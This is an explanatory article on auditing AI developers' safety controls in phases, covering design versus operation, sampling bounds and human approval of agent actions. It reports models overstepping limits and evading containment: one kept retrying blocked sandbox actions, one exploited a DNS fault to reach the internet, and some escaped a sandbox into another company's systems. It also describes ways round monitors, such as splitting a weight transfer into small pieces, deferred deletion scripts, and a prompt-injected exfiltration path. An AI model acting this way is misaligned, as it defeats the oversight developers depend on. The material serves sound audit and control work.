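# Auditing an AI developer's safety controls in phases

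## What is a phased audit of safety controls?

In a phased audit of safety controls, an auditor examines an AI developer's safety controls in separate phases, each with its own scope, dates and findings. A safety control is a technical or organisational measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harm from an AI system. Examples are a sandbox that keeps a model off the open internet, a monitor that scans the model's actions, and a review required before any release. The auditor assesses whether each control's design is good enough for its purpose and whether the control worked over a period of time. In a phased audit, these findings are made months apart, sometimes by different people, and someone has to decide what they show together.

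Most of the vocabulary comes from financial auditing, where auditors check both a company's accounts and the controls behind them. Outside auditing of AI developers is much younger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Frontier AI Auditing* that full audits of leading AI companies, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although a growing field of narrower assessments did.

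### Design and operation

Suppose a developer lets AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) write and run code on the company's machines. A monitor scans every action an agent proposes and flags the dangerous ones, such as deleting backups or sending files to an outside address. A person must review each flagged action before it goes ahead. The monitor and the review are two safety controls that serve one control objective, the outcome they exist to secure.

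An auditor can only test a precisely stated objective. *AS 2201* (PCAOB, 2007), the US audit regulator's standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, describes a control objective as "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". For example, "Keep the agents safe" is too vague to measure, but an auditor can test "No action on the danger list takes effect unless an authorised person has approved it" by comparing the list, the log of actions and the record of approvals.

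Design adequacy is whether a control would meet its objective if it worked as described. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor judges this by assuming that people with the necessary authority and competence run the control as prescribed. Operating effectiveness is whether the control worked as designed throughout a stated period, including whether the people running it had that authority and competence.

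A control can be well designed and still not work. Suppose the monitor covers every tool the agents can use, holds each flagged action until a reviewer decides, and has reviewers on duty day and night. This design meets the objective on paper, but the control fails if one reviewer on the night shift faces 900 flags and approves them in batches without opening them, or if the reviewer is a junior contractor with no power to stop a senior researcher's run.

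The opposite case, in which both controls work as designed but don't protect against a threat, is easier to miss. Suppose the monitor scans only the commands that agents type at a terminal, but the agents can also act through a web browser. All year, the reviewer opens every flag within five minutes and records a reason for every decision. An agent uploads confidential files through the browser, and the monitor doesn't flag it. An auditor who looked only at the review records would have found no problems.

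Auditors call either kind of failure a deficiency. Under the PCAOB standard, a deficiency in design exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would not meet its objective even if it operated as designed. The browser gap is a deficiency in design, while the night shift and the powerless contractor are deficiencies in operation.

When the monitor is itself a trained model, it takes some care to distinguish a design failure from an operating failure. If the developer specified that the monitor must catch 95% of dangerous actions and it catches 80%, it is not operating as designed. If the developer specified 80% and the objective needs 99%, the design is at fault. If the developer specified no figure, the auditor has no design to test against, and that absence is itself an audit finding.

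### Audits and model evaluations

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. An audit is broader than model evaluation, which makes up much of what people call AI safety testing and measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under test conditions.

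In the example, an evaluation team might give the agent 500 tasks and count how often it tries something on the danger list. It might also show the monitor 500 planted dangerous actions and count how many it flags. An auditor would want both numbers as evidence about the controls, especially the second. But neither number shows whether the monitor was running on every agent in June, whether an engineer raised the flagging threshold to shorten the review queue, or whether anyone read the flags. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the risk of a whole organisation solely from one component examined in isolation. They found that third-party assessments in 2025 concentrated on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, and comparatively rarely covered safeguards or how a company governs its risks.

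The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading developers, falls between the two. It separates capability assessments from mitigation assessments, in which outsiders may check whether a safeguard works as intended or try to get around it. Mitigation assessments come close to testing a control, though the report expressly excludes broader AI auditing. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can fail an audit even if its model behaves well in every evaluation, or have effective controls around a model with alarming capabilities.

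### A date or a period

Every conclusion about controls applies to a particular time, and the reports that businesses use to vouch for their computer systems make this explicit. Certified public accountants issue these System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports under standards from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. A SOC 2 report covers a service provider's controls over areas such as security, confidentiality and privacy, and it comes in two types.

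A Type 1 report evaluates the design and implementation of controls as of one specified date, according to the audit firm Schellman. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the Type 2 auditor gives an opinion on whether the provider described its system properly and whether its controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor must also describe the tests and their results. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance describes a test in which the auditor samples employees who left the company and confirms that it revoked their access, and documented doing so, during the review period.

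For the monitor and its reviewer, a Type 1-style conclusion dated 30 June would be that the monitor is in place, that it covers the tools it should, and that a workable review procedure exists. A Type 2-style conclusion for January to June would require a sample of flags from those six months, each traced to a decision by someone authorized to make it. Under the PCAOB standard, a report on a service provider that doesn't include tests of operation provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

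An audit opinion about a single date can cover how controls operate as well as how they are designed. In financial auditing, an auditor's opinion on a company's controls under the PCAOB standard covers both as of the end of the financial year. The auditor needs evidence that the controls operated effectively for a sufficient period before that date, which may be shorter than the year. If management replaces a faulty control in October and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor can give a clean opinion as of 31 December without testing the old one for this opinion.

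That rule suits accounts better than AI agents. A company can often correct a bookkeeping error from March before it publishes its annual figures, but fixing a monitor by December doesn't bring back files that an agent sent out in March. A conclusion about the whole period is therefore more important in an audit of safety controls, and readers need to check both which dates the conclusion covers and which dates the evidence came from.

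### Ways to split an audit

The most established way to split an audit is to examine design first and operation later. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, follows this pattern. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the rules. In stage 1, the certification body, the firm that audits the client and grants the certificate, collects documents on the design of the management system, studies the client's risk assessment and policies, and points out concerns that could become formal failures later. In stage 2, it checks whether the client has put the system into effect and follows its own policies and procedures. The interval gives the client time to fix problems found in stage 1. If significant changes occur that would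 affect the system, the certification body must consider repeating all or part of stage 1. The audit team analyses the evidence from both stages before it agrees on a conclusion. After certification, the client has a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a recertification audit in the third year, according to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), an accreditation body's summary of the general certification rules.

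ISO audit stages are similar to SOC report types, but not equivalent. ISO stage 1 is half of one audit and earns no certificate, whereas a Type 1 report is complete in itself and can be shown to customers. ISO certification also differs from a SOC report in what it assesses, which is the management system a company uses to identify risks and choose controls. A certificate therefore does not establish that a particular monitor catches dangerous actions.

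An auditor can also divide the work by time period, testing the same controls in each one. For the flag reviews, the auditor might sample January to June in July and the remaining months the following January. Financial auditors often test at an interim date and then do roll-forward work, which extends the earlier finding to the end of the audit period. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors balance testing over a longer period against testing closer to the date of the conclusion, since each gives more evidence.

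An audit split by group of controls might examine containment in one phase and monitoring in the next. The certification rules that NABCB reproduces allow something similar for companies with several sites. A single audit may cover less than the full scope, as long as all the audits together are consistent with the scope on the certificate. This condition ensures that the full scope is covered, but it does not require anyone to examine how the groups work together.

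An audit split by lifecycle stage covers training and research first, then internal use, then public release. The same monitor may run in all three stages with different settings, available tools and people on duty, so auditors need to check whether a finding from one stage holds in another. The order of the stages also matters. Public products are the easiest for an outsider to examine, but the agents in the example work inside the company, and Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer.

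Finally, different assessors can take different parts. A note in ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, says that one person may not have all the skills the job needs, so certification bodies typically appoint a group. The Frontier Model Forum similarly pairs cyber risks with a cybersecurity specialist and biological risks with a biologist. If one organisation lacks the breadth of expertise, Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or a consortium. A team under one leader is much less divided than several firms with separate contracts. The leader sees all the findings and can reassign work as problems emerge, while separate firms may have no right to read each other's evidence.

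A developer can combine these splits. It might hire one firm for security and another for monitoring, and each firm might check the controls' design in spring and their operation in autumn.

### Why split the work

One reason is that qualified auditors are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum observed in August 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models, and Brundage and colleagues call increasing the supply of auditors one of the field's most urgent challenges. Counting the firms that offer reports can overstate the supply. The AICPA says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a vendor offering SOC services.

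Another reason is that the evidence may not exist yet. An auditor can judge the design of a review procedure the week the developer writes it, but cannot judge how it operates until it has handled flags for some time. Waiting until every control has a record would leave finished controls unexamined for months and delay finding design faults that are easiest to fix early.

Models also change during an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic deep assessments of slow-moving things such as governance, fresh reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This is a reason to spread the work over the year, but findings from the earliest phases may be out of date by the time the last one ends.

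Limited access is another reason for phasing. Developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor might receive policy documents in spring, interviews in summer and raw logs only in autumn. This reason for phasing deserves the most suspicion, because a timetable that depends on the developer's consent can leave the weakest controls until last or omit them. Anything the auditor needed to examine but could not is a scope limitation, even if it is scheduled for a later phase, and it remains one until that phase takes place.

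### An invented developer

The following example uses an invented developer to put numbers on these problems. The developer is not modelled on any real company, and its figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple. It has 20 safety controls, which one auditor examines in four quarterly phases of five controls each. The auditor gives a single conclusion at the end of the year.

| Phase | Quarter | Group | The five controls |
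|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January–March | Containment | Sandbox; filter on outgoing network traffic; limits on agents' credentials; separation of test and live systems; emergency shutdown |
| 2 | April–June | Monitoring | Action monitor; log of agents' actions; alarm if a monitor stops; scan of messages between agents; regular trials with planted dangerous actions |
| 3 | July–September | Human response | Review of each flag; escalation to a duty manager; authority to halt a run; incident investigation; reviewer training |
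| 4 | October–December | Security and release | Protection of model weights; checks on staff access; testing before release; release approval; approval of changes to safety settings |

In each phase, the auditor tests the design of that phase's five controls and samples their operation during that quarter only. The auditor does not return to them unless the plan provides for roll-forward work. The conclusion, dated 31 December, is meant to cover all 20 controls for the whole year. The auditor tests the action monitor in phase 2, the review of its flags in phase 3, and the approval of changes to its settings in phase 4.

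## How does an auditor judge whether a control is well designed?

An auditor judges a control's design by asking whether the control would meet its objective if it worked perfectly. Before asking this, the auditor names the harm, draws the threat path (the sequence of events leading to the harm, with the controls that should stop it at each step) and states the control objective. The auditor then records what the control is, who owns it, what information it uses and what happens when it breaks.

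### From a harm to a control

Under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors similarly begin with the overall risks to a company's accounts, ask "what could go wrong?", and work down to the controls that address each risk. An auditor who began with the invented developer's list of 20 controls could find all of them well designed and not notice that the developer needed another. Starting with the harm also saves work, because financial auditors don't have to test a control if its failure could not reasonably lead to a material misstatement.

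Suppose the harm is that an agent copies an unreleased model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, to a server outside the company. One threat path at the invented developer looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Control that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to upload the weights | None |
| 2 | The agent finds a credential that opens the weight store | Limits on agents' credentials |
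| 3 | The agent proposes a command that copies the files | Action monitor, which holds the command |
| 4 | A request for approval reaches a person | Review of each flag |
| 5 | The files leave the company's network | Filter on outgoing network traffic |

The gap at step 1 is not necessarily a deficiency, because the developer may have decided that it can't screen every web page and that the later steps are enough. The auditor has to find out whether anyone made that decision and whether the later steps justify it.

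Examining one path to a harm is rarely enough, because the same harm can happen in other ways. An employee might ask the agent to copy the weights, or the agent might do it unprompted because a copy on a faster server would help it finish a task. Financial auditors make a related distinction between error and fraud. The PCAOB standard notes that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than honest mistakes, because someone committing fraud tries to get past them.

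Agents can also look for ways past a control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. A sandbox with a small gap might be adequate for a model that gives up after one refusal, but the same sandbox might be inadequate for a model that tries 200 times. An auditor should therefore write down what each step of the path assumes about the model's behaviour.

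The auditor next considers the objective, and for step 4 could sharpen the earlier wording to "No action on the danger list takes effect unless an authorised person, other than whoever started the task, has approved that specific action." These additions rule out self-approval and blanket permission, and an auditor can check both against records.

The auditor then identifies the control's owner, inputs and failure response. The owner is the person who answers for the control and can get it changed. The inputs are the information the control acts on, and the auditor asks where they come from and whether the agent can alter them. The failure response is what happens when the control stops working. For example, if OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for managing research workloads, becomes unavailable, the models' output stops, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*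 (2026), a Japanese news report. A fault in Control Room therefore interrupts OpenAI's research but doesn't leave the models running without a way to stop them.

Whether a control would meet its objective often depends on timing. Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. That could be enough for one agent, but OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds also excludes the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop.

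Timing also determines whether a control can prevent a harm or only detect it. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI uses an AI reviewer for training runs and for employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer checks the agent's reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. The agent may already have acted by the end of a turn, so this check could not meet the objective "No unauthorised transfer takes place", however accurate the reviewer is. It could meet the objective "Staff learn of any unauthorised transfer within 30 minutes".

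### Following one case from start to finish

Staff may not operate a control the way its documents describe. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one real case from start to finish and compares each step with the documented process. An auditor of safety controls could trace a single alert, much as a financial auditor might trace a single payment.

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 would be a good case for an auditor to study. During training, a model exploited a fault in the setup of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company stopped the work two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reported.

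An auditor walking through this case would examine the log of the model's query, the alert, the message to the responder, the responder's notes and the record of the shutdown. The auditor would also ask the people involved what they saw and what they were allowed to do. Most of the questions would concern the two and a half hours. The responder may have needed that long to understand the alert, or may have understood it at once but had no authority to stop the run. More training might fix the first problem, but the second requires a design change. OpenAI's current design stops the work automatically when the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, so an auditor would need a new walkthrough to see the automatic stop operate.

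A walkthrough shows that each step of a control exists and that the auditor has understood it, but not that the control works reliably. An auditor who sees staff respond to one alert in three minutes learns little about how they will respond to the next hundred, and nothing about incidents that the monitor never flagged. Financial auditors sometimes miss this distinction. Ciferi, an auditing website, cites a 2022 inspection report in which the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, found firms presenting a walkthrough of one transaction as evidence that a control had operated effectively. The firms needed separate tests covering the whole period to support that claim.

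Who chooses the case also matters, because a developer may pick the alert it handled best. A single case follows only one branch of a procedure, so to understand an approval process, an auditor should trace at least one request that the reviewer approved, one that the reviewer rejected and one that nobody answered.

### An example: human approval of high-risk actions

Suppose the invented developer has written this design for human approval. The action monitor holds any agent command that deletes backups, copies model weights, changes a safety setting or sends more than 10 gigabytes outside the company. One reviewer is on duty at all times and sees the command with a short explanation written by the agent. A researcher in charge of a run may approve its requests when a deadline is close. If nobody answers within 30 minutes, the command goes ahead. The developer expects 480 requests a day.

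The auditor first tests coverage by asking whether an agent could cause the same harm without triggering a request. The 10-gigabyte limit applies to each command, so an agent could send nine gigabytes ten times. An agent could also write a script that deletes the backups and leave it for the company's scheduling software to run later. Creating a text file is not on the danger list, so writing the script would not trigger a request. To find such gaps systematically, the auditor can list every tool that agents have and try to produce each forbidden effect with each tool. With eight tools and four effects, that makes 32 combinations.

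Next, the auditor examines what the reviewer knows. The reviewer may not be able to tell from the command alone that an innocent-looking folder contains model weights. The explanation could fill this gap, but the agent writes it, so the reviewer has to rely on the agent's own account to judge its action. A better design would show the reviewer the original task, the folder's contents, the destination and the agent's recent actions, all taken from logs that the agent cannot edit.

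The reviewer also needs enough time for every request. Suppose a proper review takes five minutes. One person is on duty around the clock and can handle 12 requests an hour, but the 480 daily requests come in at 20 an hour if they arrive evenly. The other eight wait until the 30 minutes run out and then go ahead. Over a day, 192 high-risk actions take effect without approval, even though the monitor, the reviewer and the timer all work as designed. The staffing plan makes this unavoidable, so the deficiency is in the design.

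Reviews by people are hard to audit even in finance, where auditors have decades of practice. PCAOB staff (2013) reported that inspectors had frequently cited significant deficiencies in how auditors tested management review controls, in which a manager examines figures and decides whether they look right. Approval by clicking a button is similarly hard to audit, because the click doesn't record what the reviewer looked at or would have rejected. The auditor should therefore ask for the rules reviewers use to decide, and check whether two reviewers applying them to the same request would reach the same answer.

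The third test is whether someone can override the control. Under the invented design, a researcher with a deadline can approve requests from a run that the same researcher started, which directly violates the control's objective. Less obviously, an engineer might shorten the danger list, or an agent might hold a credential that lets it write to the approval system. The PCAOB standard treats controls over management override as important at every company. For agents, Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) lists a human approval gate for sensitive actions and dual control for high-risk categories as available controls. Dual control requires two people to approve, which would double this developer's daily reviewing time from 40 hours to 80.

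Finally, the auditor asks what happens when no one answers an approval request. This design treats silence as approval. If it rejected unanswered requests instead, the control would still meet its objective when the reviewer was ill or the approval system was down. But automatic rejection also stalls legitimate work, and researchers start asking for a shorter danger list. A workable design might pass the request to a duty manager after 15 minutes and reject it after 30. The auditor would also check how long an approval lasts. If a reviewer approves a transfer at 10:00 and the agent runs it at 16:00, the files may have changed since the review.

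The auditor would judge this design inadequate, citing gaps in coverage, information that comes from the agent, too few reviewers, self-approval and approval by default. The developer could fix most of these within weeks. Adding reviewers alone would not be enough, because an agent could still split a transfer into smaller pieces.

### Where the criteria come from

The approval process was easy to judge because its objective was precise. The criteria available to an auditor of a real developer are more exact about procedures than about results. Under the PCAOB standard, a financial auditor uses the same suitable, recognised control framework that management uses. AI developers, however, write their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they share elements, such as conditions for halting development and timetables for evaluations, but notes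 that each policy is unique.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with Critical capability, the same condition also applies during development. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. It also states that the update strengthened the requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice.

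An auditor can test the procedure behind such a decision. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Records should show whether each group did its part and what evidence it had. It is much harder to test whether the company has met a criterion that depends on the word "sufficiently", especially when the company both wrote the criterion and judges whether it has been met.

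The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI adds an outside source of criteria, although part of it still reaches the auditor through a document that the developer writes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the safety and security framework that the company uses under the Code. It covers what the Code calls "systemic risks", while the Preparedness Framework covers severe harm from particular capabilities. The two overlap, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer document in May 2026. An auditor must therefore specify which document they are judging a control against, since the control might satisfy one and not the other.

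Some commitments under the Code specify exactly when a developer must act. OpenAI commits to reassess at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. An auditor can check dates and triggers like these, but they don't determine how many reviewers an approval process needs.

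Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (June 2026) come closest to working instructions for an auditor. For secure development, the guidelines have auditors interview the control owners and obtain a complete inventory of models developed or modified during the audit period. Auditors then compare the inventory with training logs to find missing models before choosing which ones to examine. For agents, they inspect the model's refusals and output filters, review the documented limits on its use, and find out whether it can plan actions and call other software.

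These instructions specify what evidence to collect more often than how good a control must be. For input screening, for example, auditors must confirm "adequate coverage" of prompt attacks (inputs written to manipulate a model), but the item sets no detection rate. The guidelines call for professional judgement, so two competent auditors could follow the same steps, collect the same evidence and disagree about the result.

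When criteria are vague, an auditor can ask the developer to commit to a measurable version before testing starts, because a developer that sees the results first can choose a target it has already met. For example, the developer might replace "sufficiently minimized" with "the monitor flags at least 99% of planted attempts to copy weights, and no attempt proceeds without approval". The auditor can then report whether the control meets that version and publish the wording, so readers can judge whether the target was demanding enough.

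If the developer won't commit to a figure, the auditor can still report useful facts, such as that each reviewer has three minutes per request when a proper review takes five. The auditor can also identify designs that fail under any reasonable reading of the requirement. For example, no sensible interpretation of "sufficiently minimized" allows 192 unapproved high-risk actions a day. If a design doesn't clearly fail but there is no precise standard to judge it against, the auditor should not call it adequate without qualification. The auditor can conclude at most that the developer followed its own process and that the audit found no specific gap.

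### When a model moves to the next stage

An auditor's judgement of a control's design also depends on the model's lifecycle stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers of protection whose roles change over three lifecycle stages. The first layer is alignment, or training the model to behave as its developers intend. The second is security and sandboxing, which limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach. The third blocks dangerous requests and actions, and the fourth monitors behaviour so that people can respond.

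| Lifecycle stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in sandboxes | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' practical work, outside the research sandbox | Alignment, classifiers that detect dangerous content or actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by people and organisations more broadly | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

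OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on sandboxing during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, using sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the work from the underlying computer, and network barriers around the whole cluster. 日本時事新聞 reported that when employees start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. An auditor who found the research sandbox adequate in March could not apply that finding to internal use in June, because the model would then be working outside the sandbox.

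Human approval also has to change from phase to phase. During training, models carry out far too many operations for a reviewer to approve each one. During internal use, OpenAI generally requires employees to use Codex with Auto-Review, which identifies potentially risky operations and refers them back to the user. An employee can often tell whether an operation makes sense, but an auditor would ask who is exempt and whether someone waiting for a task to finish is the right person to approve the operation. After public release, asking the user for approval can prevent accidents, but it doesn't protect against deliberate misuse because the user may be the attacker.

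OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it assesses at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. An auditor can repeat the design assessment at each of these reviews. The reviews don't prove that the design is adequate, since earlier evaluations had missed the failures that emerged when employees used the long-running model. OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. The auditor would need a list of the remaining settings and the reason for leaving each one out.

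The company strengthened its requirements after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when its models escaped a sandbox and broke into another company's systems. The company's November account is evidence of what it intends the new design to achieve. An auditor would need configurations, staffing plans and walkthroughs from inside the company to judge whether the design can achieve it.

### Reviews of published documents

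People outside a developer can usually see only its published documents. GuideLight used such documents in August 2026 to grade five developers on six practices, and companies replied that the grading missed controls they had not disclosed.

The objection is partly fair. A developer may have a careful approval process and keep the details private so that attackers can't study them. A low grade based on published documents therefore means that the public has little evidence of a practice, which may still exist. But the developer still shouldn't get a higher grade, because outsiders can't check a control that it hasn't disclosed. The developer could make a more convincing case by showing the control to an independent auditor and letting the auditor publish a conclusion without the sensitive details.

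High grades need similar caution. A developer might promise in a published policy that a person approves every high-risk action, and someone grading the documents could reasonably give credit for it. But the invented developer could publish the same policy without mentioning its 30-minute timer or its single overworked reviewer. Published documents are most useful for finding missing commitments, contradictions and criteria too vague to test. They also give an auditor a list of claims to check after gaining inside access.

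## How does an auditor show that a control worked over a period?

An auditor shows that a control worked over a period by obtaining a complete list of the occasions when it should have acted, testing a random sample of them, and calculating the highest failure rate consistent with the results.

A year without incidents doesn't show that a control worked. Under the PCAOB standard, a financial auditor has to test a control directly and can't infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. If no model weights left the invented developer this year, the action monitor may have stopped every attempt, or no agent may have tried. It usually takes less evidence to show that a control failed. Evidence from one night can't show that the review worked all year, but it could be enough to show that the review failed if a reviewer approved 900 flags that night without opening them.

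### Four kinds of evidence

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily give. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using the review of flags as the example.

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks reviewers how they decide and what they do when the queue is long | They may describe the written procedure and not their habits |
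| Observation | Sits beside a reviewer for a shift | The reviewer may take more care than usual |
| Inspection | Reads the records of past flags and decisions | A record may show a click with no thought behind it |
| Re-performance | Decides past flags again from the original logs and compares the answers | The auditor may lack context that the reviewer had |

Inquiry is never enough on its own, but it helps an auditor decide where to look. An engineer might mention that the monitor was down for a weekend in May, which would not appear in any policy document.

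Observation gives evidence only about the time the auditor is watching, and an eight-hour shift is a tiny part of the 8,760 hours in a year. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, also warns that people may work differently when someone observes them. Unannounced visits at different hours reduce these problems. Financial auditors also vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

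Inspection can cover the whole period, but only if the records contain enough detail. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US organisation for public company auditors, warns that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review was effective. Auditors typically look for how the reviewer investigated a problem and what they concluded. For a flag, the record might show the folder the reviewer opened, the question they sent to the researcher, and the reason for their decision. Collecting 500 entries that read only "approved, 02:14" doesn't help much, because more evidence of the same type can't make up for its poor quality.

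For re-performance, the auditor could take 60 past flags, hide the original decisions and ask a qualified colleague to decide each one. If the colleague rejects four that the original reviewer approved, the auditor investigates those four. The colleague should work from the original logs, since a summary by the developer might leave out the detail that should have led to a rejection.

### A complete list of events

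Suppose the auditor asks the hypothetical developer for a list of the year's flags and picks 60 at random. If the monitor was off for a week in June, the list contains no flags from that week, so the sample can't reveal the problem. If the developer exported only closed cases, the sample also excludes every request that nobody answered. Under PCAOB rules, auditors who use information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that ensure it is.

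Financial auditors often don't do enough to check the data and reports they rely on. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports this kind of failing in about 17% of the comment forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles. A comment form is the first notice of a problem that inspectors send to an audit firm. In some cases, auditors chose items to test from a company's list without doing enough to check that the list was complete.

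The right list also depends on which failure the auditor is looking for. To find dangerous actions that the monitor missed, the auditor has to start with the log of all agent actions, not the list of flags, and check which ones the monitor flagged.

The log of actions may be incomplete, so the auditor compares it with a record from another source, such as the bill for computing time. If the bill covers 10,000 agent-hours and the log accounts for 9,400, the developer has to explain the other 600. Until it does, the auditor can't draw a conclusion that covers every agent, though the missing hours don't prove that anything went wrong.

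Once the list is complete, the auditor should select the main sample at random. Choosing the most suspicious flags is a good way to find problems, but the PCAOB doesn't let auditors project results from hand-picked items to the whole list. An auditor might test 60 random flags and the 20 most suspicious ones, and report the two sets of results separately.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor tests 25 random flags and finds that reviewers handled all of them correctly. The control may still fail sometimes. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance that one test is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* tests in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor finds the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

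(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This value of *p* is the upper 95% bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length would have no failures less than 5% of the time. The last column of the table applies the bound to the 480 approval requests the invented developer expects each day.

| Tests with no failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
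|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 87 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 54 |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 24 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | About one every two days |

The bound doesn't estimate how often the control fails. A review process that passes 25 tests may never fail, but 25 tests can't rule out a failure rate of 11%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the harm a failure would cause. It might be tolerable for a control over expense claims if a second check backs up the control, but not for the only control that stops an agent from copying model weights.

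Establishing a low bound takes a lot of time when people do the testing. If each record takes ten minutes to inspect, 2,995 records take about 500 hours. Software can sometimes remove the need for a sample, and PCAOB lists the use of automated procedures as one situation in which an auditor might examine every item. At the invented developer, a program could match every high-risk action in the year's log to an approval by an authorised person. The match wouldn't show whether the person had thought about the decision, so the auditor would still need to test that on a sample.

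One failure in 59 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from just under 5% to about 7.8%, and the auditor would need 93 tests with only one failure to bring it back under 5%. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can be effective despite deviations, but the auditor must determine what each one means. For example, a reviewer who clicked the wrong button once is a different problem from a system that approved everything on Sundays. The auditor should also decide how many tests to do before seeing the results, because adding tests until the bound looks good makes the calculation misleading.

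Even a properly drawn sample can, by chance, make a bad control look good or a good one look bad. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, tells auditors to use professional judgement in assessing this risk.

### Adding results across phases

In the invented developer's plan, the auditor tests the review of flags only in phase 3. Suppose the auditor instead runs 15 tests in each of the four phases and finds no failures. Each phase alone gives an upper bound of 18.1% on the failure rate, while all 60 tests pooled give a bound of just under 5%.

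Pooling is valid only if the control and the conditions stayed the same, including the staffing, the approval rules, the mix of requests and the models that sent them. Suppose the review never failed in three of the quarters but failed 18% of the time in the summer, when a new model sent more complicated requests. There would still be about a one in 20 chance that all 60 tests found no failures, and a reader who saw "under 5%" would greatly underestimate the summer failure rate. If 80% of the year's requests also came in the summer, the failure rate for the whole year would be about 14%.

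If the developer had replaced the review process on 1 July, only the 30 tests from the second half of the year would apply to the new process, and their bound is 9.5%. When an auditor can't show that conditions stayed the same, reporting each quarter separately is safer. Getting each quarter's bound below 5% would take 59 clean tests per quarter, or 236 for the year.

Results for different controls can't be pooled. If the auditor runs 15 clean tests on each of four controls (the sandbox, the action monitor, the review of flags and release approval), the bound for each control is still 18.1%. Reporting "60 tests, no failures" would be accurate but would make the evidence sound much stronger than it is.

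### Software rules and trained monitors

Some controls need far fewer tests. Suppose the filter on outgoing traffic blocks every address not on an approved list. The auditor tries to send a file to an unlisted address, and the filter blocks it. If the program and the list stay the same, the filter will do the same thing in March and October, so repeating the test adds very little. One test can be enough for each kind of case the rule covers.

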